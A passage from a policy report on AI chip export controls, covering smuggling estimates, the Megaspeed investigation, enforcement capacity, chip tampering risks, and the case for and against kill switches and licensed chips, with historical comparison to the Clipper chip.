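Later estimates add 2025. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the source of the higher figure of 660,000 given earlier. It combines two calculations:

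- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false claims and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion. The median was 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the amount each might sell, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was 700,000.

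The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may include some of the same chips and the second calculation borrows assumptions from CNAS. Two cases, involving servers made by Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89% of the alleged total, and nobody has proved either in court. Epoch AI also says it cannot tell from the evidence whether the detection rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

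Even so, all three estimates suggest that enforcement has been weak. By Epoch AI's figures, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. But the existing system had no complete register of chips and no compulsory location checks, and selling the smuggled chips is legal inside China. The figures are a better guide to how much smuggling to expect under an agreement without China than under one that included it, because Chinese police would help to enforce an agreement China had joined.

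### Prosecutions

The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration. In the largest case, three people allegedly conspired to send servers worth billions of dollars to China, using false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, prosecutors charged a Californian business owner with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (Department of Justice, *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China*, 2026).

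The alleged dummy servers show why inspectors should use attestation as well as counting boxes.

The threat of prison may deter other smugglers, but prosecutions usually come too late to recover the chips, which stay in use. Epoch AI points out that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct earlier shipments, so smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept.

### The Megaspeed investigation

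Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. In its checks, Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves 50,000 (37%) unexplained, though this does not prove they went to China. With a complete register, the random audits Belfield proposes would easily find a gap this large.

The Department of Justice says the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list.

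The Commerce Department waited another 17 months before adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that officials will normally refuse these licences. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to a New York Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

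Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The criminal investigation was continuing in December 2026. Prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness and might not charge anyone, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*.

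Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately end their analysis when someone detects a violation. In the Megaspeed case, the long delay began at that point. A better sensor would not have helped if officials were unwilling or unable to act on what they already suspected.

### Too few investigators

BIS, which enforces the export rules, has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, and has asked Congress for 290 more. These figures come from *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. It also summarises a report in The Atlantic that BIS agents had been protecting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time. The Commerce Department confirmed the temporary assignments and cited serious threats against him. Nobody has shown that the assignments delayed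 a smuggling case.

BIS has also lost expertise. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials said that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including the bureau's main chip expert. One said that staff had been unable to add companies to the Entity List. The former officials were anonymous and critical of Lutnick, but the official record supports their account, showing no additions for more than a year after 9 October 2025, the first gap that long since 2008.

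Even a fully staffed BIS would struggle to search for small clusters. If two agents spent two days at each of 30,000 data centres, the visits would take 120,000 working days, or a year's work for 545 agents. Even with the 290 extra agents it has requested, BIS would have fewer than 490 for all its work.

Smugglers can also outspend BIS. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The White House had asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

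### Rewards for informants

An informant can give investigators an address they might never find on their own. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Under the bill, people whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Employers could not punish them for reporting, and BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

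CNAS thinks several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. A fine of that size would earn the informant a reward of $20–60 million, enough to persuade a technician to risk a career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar scheme for financial fraud, which has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011 and helped to collect at least $7 billion in penalties.

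But informants promised a share of the fines would get nothing if the fines could not be collected. A shell company may have no assets by the time investigators reach it, and a foreign government running a secret cluster would not pay. A treaty would need to offer informants a fixed reward for finding undeclared chips, and perhaps resettlement abroad. The 60-day deadline would also give BIS more work, so Congress would need to provide more staff along with the rewards.

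### Tampering with controlled chips

An owner may also try to defeat a chip's controls. Aarne and Petrie divide such attacks on FlexHEG devices into three broad classes: tampering with the chips during manufacture, diverting finished chips to a secret site, and altering them inside a known data centre.

Physical access matters most once the chips have disappeared, because someone with a secret site can work on them for months, damage a few while learning, and try again. In a monitored building, the attacker has to get past cameras and seals and hide the result from every later inspection. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that anyone who had corrupted a batch at the factory could not arrange to buy it.

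The number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the aim. Training a large model in secret would take thousands, misusing an existing model only a few, and stealing a model's weights perhaps just one. Random inspection is therefore much better at preventing secret training than theft. Suppose inspectors examine 1% of a 20,000-chip cluster each month and always recognise tampering:

- If the owner has altered 200 chips, the inspectors have an 87% chance of finding at least one in the first month.
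- If the owner has altered one chip, they have a 1% chance in the first month and an 11% chance over a year.

If each examination spotted tampering only half the time, the 87% chance of detection would fall to 63%. That would still be a serious risk for a company with a lot to lose. It would not deter a thief who needed one chip for one day, so the model's weights would need their own protection.

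### Chips made outside the system

A government could avoid having to tamper with controls by making chips without them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. As models need less computing power, simpler factories could become useful, and these could be easier to hide. Even then, a factory would be bigger than the cluster it supplied, so inspectors would probably lose the ability to find clusters before they lost the ability to find factories.

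China's chip production poses a different problem, because much of it is public. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Assuming each does half the work of an H100, they equal 286,000 H100s, enough for 14 clusters of 20,000. A full year at that pace would exceed the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Shipments can differ from production because they may include older stock, but on these figures ending smuggling would no longer be enough to keep China short of computing power.

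The United States has tried to limit this production. Its November 2026 rule restricts chips made for unapproved designers, even designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight warn of immediate disruption for designers based in Israel that are not already approved. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by pressing allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking machines in China.

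Restrictions on chipmaking machines could slow China's output, and Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking them as well as chips. But only China can admit inspectors to its factories or order those factories to put controls in their chips. It would have little reason to do either unless it got something in return, such as access to the machines or to foreign AI chips.

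## What harm could controllable chips do?

A chip that needs permission to run gives power to whoever grants the permission. They could abuse that power, and a thief or a careless engineer could also do damage with it. The public debate has mostly been about kill switches, which let someone disable a device remotely, and backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass a device's security.

### Nvidia, China and the H20

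At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. The quoted statement includes no technical evidence.

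Nvidia replied about a week later through its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The company published the reply in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*), and it was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denied that the company's chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and urged American policymakers not to require them. He called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one flaw could compromise every chip that had them. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

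Nvidia's later location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is still far from a kill switch, because the program that customers install only reads data, according to TecnoAndroid. But for the foreign cloud companies that Nvidia now requires to use it, the tool no longer meets Reber's own condition that such tools be optional.

China's later actions are harder to link to the H20 meeting. Reuters' sources did not say which agency issued the November 2025 order to remove foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. A year later, Nvidia was still earning $2.4 billion a quarter from its weaker chips in China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The company has since said it no longer sells the H200, the most advanced chip it could legally send to China.

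### Does the Chip Security Act forbid kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill of that name and claims that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring them.

The Senate bill of May 2025 required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, but it did not mention kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this phrase as slowing the chips down or installing a kill switch. Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* attributed to Bill Foster a claim that Nvidia would put a kill switch in its chips, although the bill did not require one.

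The reassurance came in a draft dated 15 July 2025, two weeks before China summoned Nvidia. Under that draft, the Act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or undermine its cybersecurity. The draft does not use the word "backdoor". Huizenga's version of June 2026 stops Commerce from using the Act to require a kill switch.

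Neither version prevents Nvidia from adding a kill switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in a later law such as Foster's planned licensing bill. The July 2025 draft would let Commerce offer faster export licences for chips with stronger security mechanisms, which might give manufacturers a commercial reason to exceed the Act's requirements.

### The Clipper chip

Both sides of this dispute refer to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen in.

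In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Each chip sent a block of data that the police needed in order to recover the key for a call, and the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit code. A user could therefore try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average.

The scheme had other problems besides the technical flaw. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not check it properly. Many people did not trust the government with the keys, even though they were split between two of its own agencies. Customers also had alternatives, including free encryption software such as PGP. The government eventually abandoned the scheme.

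Reber cites the Clipper chip as proof that backdoors endanger users. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks need no new hardware, cannot read a customer's data and would not be a secret government programme. That is a good answer for location checks, but it applies less fully to other proposals, since embedded locks and FlexHEG would need new hardware. An operating licence would not let anyone read a customer's data, but FlexHEG's guarantee processor might have access to much of it, so Clipper is a more serious warning for FlexHEG.

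The flaw Blaze discovered let dishonest users escape a control that honest users still had to accept. A badly designed chip licence could do the same, which is a different risk from the one Reber emphasises.

### A stolen key or a faulty update

Hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use Nvidia's GPUs, according to Reber, so a mass shutdown could endanger lives. Most of the proposals cover only data-centre chips, so they would not affect a processor inside a scanner, but a hospital might still depend on software that runs in a data centre.

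What an attacker could do depends on the design:

- **Remote shutdown.** Someone who stole the key could send the "off" command to every chip that was online.
- **Expiring licences.** A stolen key would help smugglers but would not stop any chips. They would stop if the licensing authority lost its keys, suffered a long attack on its servers or refused to renew.
- **Firmware updates.** Someone with the manufacturer's signing key could create an update that disabled any chip on which it was installed. This danger already exists, because manufacturers sign firmware today.

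A mass shutdown would cost chip owners about $970 million a day if it stopped all 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and each would otherwise have earned $2 an hour. Their customers could lose much more.

Chips with expiring licences can keep running through a short failure at the licensing authority if their owners renew early. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly. A three-day failure would stop about 10% of chips if owners renewed on the last day, but none if they renewed a week early. However, Petrie's embedded locks lose their remaining allowance when the power goes off, so a data centre that had a power cut during the failure could not restart.

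Longer licences would give more protection against such failures, but they could also let a smuggled chip run longer before it stopped. Using different keys for different batches of chips avoids that trade-off. With 20 equal batches, losing one key would affect about a million H100-equivalents instead of all 20.2 million. A manufacturer can also limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to 1% of chips first.

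### Surveillance and coercion

A Tech Policy Press essay opposing chip tracking warns that it could reveal sensitive locations to an attacker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that timing checks can locate a chip only to within about 50 miles (80 km). It also says that companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

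This second assurance is incomplete, because the original Senate bill and the July 2025 draft both let Commerce require exporters to supply information for its own register of chips. A spy could learn much more from a stolen copy of that register than from a timing check, because the register might list exact addresses and customers' names.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also points out that data-centre operators already collect more revealing information, including each chip's temperature and power use. But that is a reason to worry about who else receives those readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used such readings to detect training. Nvidia's tool sends data about the chips' condition to Nvidia's servers, so the company could learn when a customer was training if the data is detailed enough.

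Requiring a licence to run a chip makes coercion a bigger danger. A government can already withhold future shipments through ordinary export controls, but operating licences would also let it stop chips that a foreign company had already bought. The 145-day training run on 20,000 chips described earlier would need five successive 30-day licences, and a government in a trade dispute could refuse any of them.

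The Trump administration has already bargained over permission to sell chips, approving sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. An authority that issued operating licences could make similar demands every time one came up for renewal.

Manufacturers could abuse the same power. Nvidia might refuse to renew licences for an old model to sell newer chips, or favour customers who bought its networking equipment. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The comparison fits a control that the manufacturer can use at will better than it fits a licence that renews automatically for every owner who meets published conditions.

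### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Reber also warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". If customers bought uncontrolled chips instead, American companies would lose sales and regulators could no longer monitor those customers' computing power.

China offers some support for this argument, since its regulator questioned Nvidia over the mere possibility of remote controls. Huawei's growth is weaker evidence, because US export restrictions and China's own industrial policy also contributed to it.

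Industry arguments often combine the issues of sales bans and built-in controls. Nvidia and AMD say that overly broad restrictions could encourage China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market where it can improve its products. That is an objection to banning sales, whereas controls could help Nvidia if they led the US government to allow sales it would otherwise block.

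The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's main reply is that without a way to check where chips are, the government has to choose between restricting sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. The group says verification would let the government allow more sales to trusted countries. This argument depends on the government relaxing its restrictions, and under the Senate bill, Commerce would only have to report any recommendations for doing so.

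Buyers would have to weigh the risk of a shutdown against the alternatives. If a company thought there was a 2% chance each year of permanently losing the use of a $25,000 chip, its expected loss would be about $500 a year. Most companies would probably prefer that to a chip half as fast. A foreign defence ministry might not accept any risk of another government switching off its computers.

Customers would probably be slower to find substitutes for controlled AI chips than for Clipper. They could download PGP for free, but a substitute chip would have to come from another company with an advanced factory, and few such companies exist. Huawei's growth suggests that substitution could become easier.

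### Who gets to use the computing power?

The most serious objection is that if advanced AI depends on licensed chips, whoever holds the signing key can decide who may develop it. A government could limit every private company and foreign country while exempting its own laboratories, or a large developer could lobby for rules that only it could afford to follow.

Supporters of chip controls can reply that five companies already own most of the computing power and that Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips first. A licensing system could limit the largest owners as well as the smallest, which no regulator does now.

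Measures that make chips easier to supervise often also make it easier to seize power. If small buyers used chips through the cloud instead of owning them, as *The Closing Window* recommends, inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. But a government that wanted to control all AI development would also have fewer companies to pressure, and researchers with no chips of their own would find it harder to resist.

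How much this matters depends on who seems most likely to misuse powerful AI. People who expect a single group to misuse it will want controls strong enough to stop that group, but those who expect that group to be the government controlling the chips will prefer many independent owners. Limits that applied equally to the government's own chips would partly satisfy both, as long as outsiders could check them.

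### What safeguards exist?

The proposed safeguards would make abuse harder, but most of them have not reached a working AI chip:

| Safeguard | Harm it would reduce | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Hidden backdoors | An open-source monitoring program from Nvidia, but no open lock in an AI chip |
| Approval by several parties | Key theft and abuse by one government | The cryptography, but no chip-licensing system that uses it |
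| Fixed rules | Arbitrary shutdown | Proposals |
| Limited reports | Surveillance | Prototypes for location checks and model tests |

Open designs let rival governments and independent experts look for backdoors before a chip goes on sale, which Clipper's secrecy prevented. But factories could still add something that is not in the published design, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips. Similarly, customers can see what Nvidia's open-source program collects, but not what Nvidia does with the data.

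To prevent one person or country from controlling the licences, a system could require signatures from any three of five organisations. If each had an independent 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance of thieves getting three keys would be about one in 100,000. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but if each organisation were unreachable 1% of the time, renewals would fail about 5% of the time. The organisations would also have to be independent of one another, unlike the two agencies that were to hold the Clipper keys.

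Fixed rules would specify when an owner qualifies for renewal and what evidence could justify a refusal. Owners would get notice and a right of appeal, and an expired licence could slow the chip down while they waited for a decision. FlexHEG's designers want the hardware to enforce such rules. Some decisions would still need human judgement, because the rules couldn't anticipate every emergency.

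Reports from chips can protect privacy by including only the information the regulator needs. A location service could confirm that a chip is in a permitted country without revealing its temperature, power use or exact address. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes of location checks already run on H100s. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues goes further by certifying a model's test score while keeping the model secret, though it runs on ordinary processors.

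These safeguards can conflict. If the United States and China both had to sign every operating licence, neither could authorise chips alone, but either could shut down all of them by refusing to sign. Letting chips run until both countries objected would avoid this, but a smuggled chip that never received the order to stop would keep running.

As a compromise, automatic servers in several countries could renew every registered chip's licence unless three of five member countries voted to stop the renewal. A smuggled chip would drop off the register and its licence would expire, but no single member could shut down another's chips. However, each server would need a signing key, and each extra key would give thieves another target.
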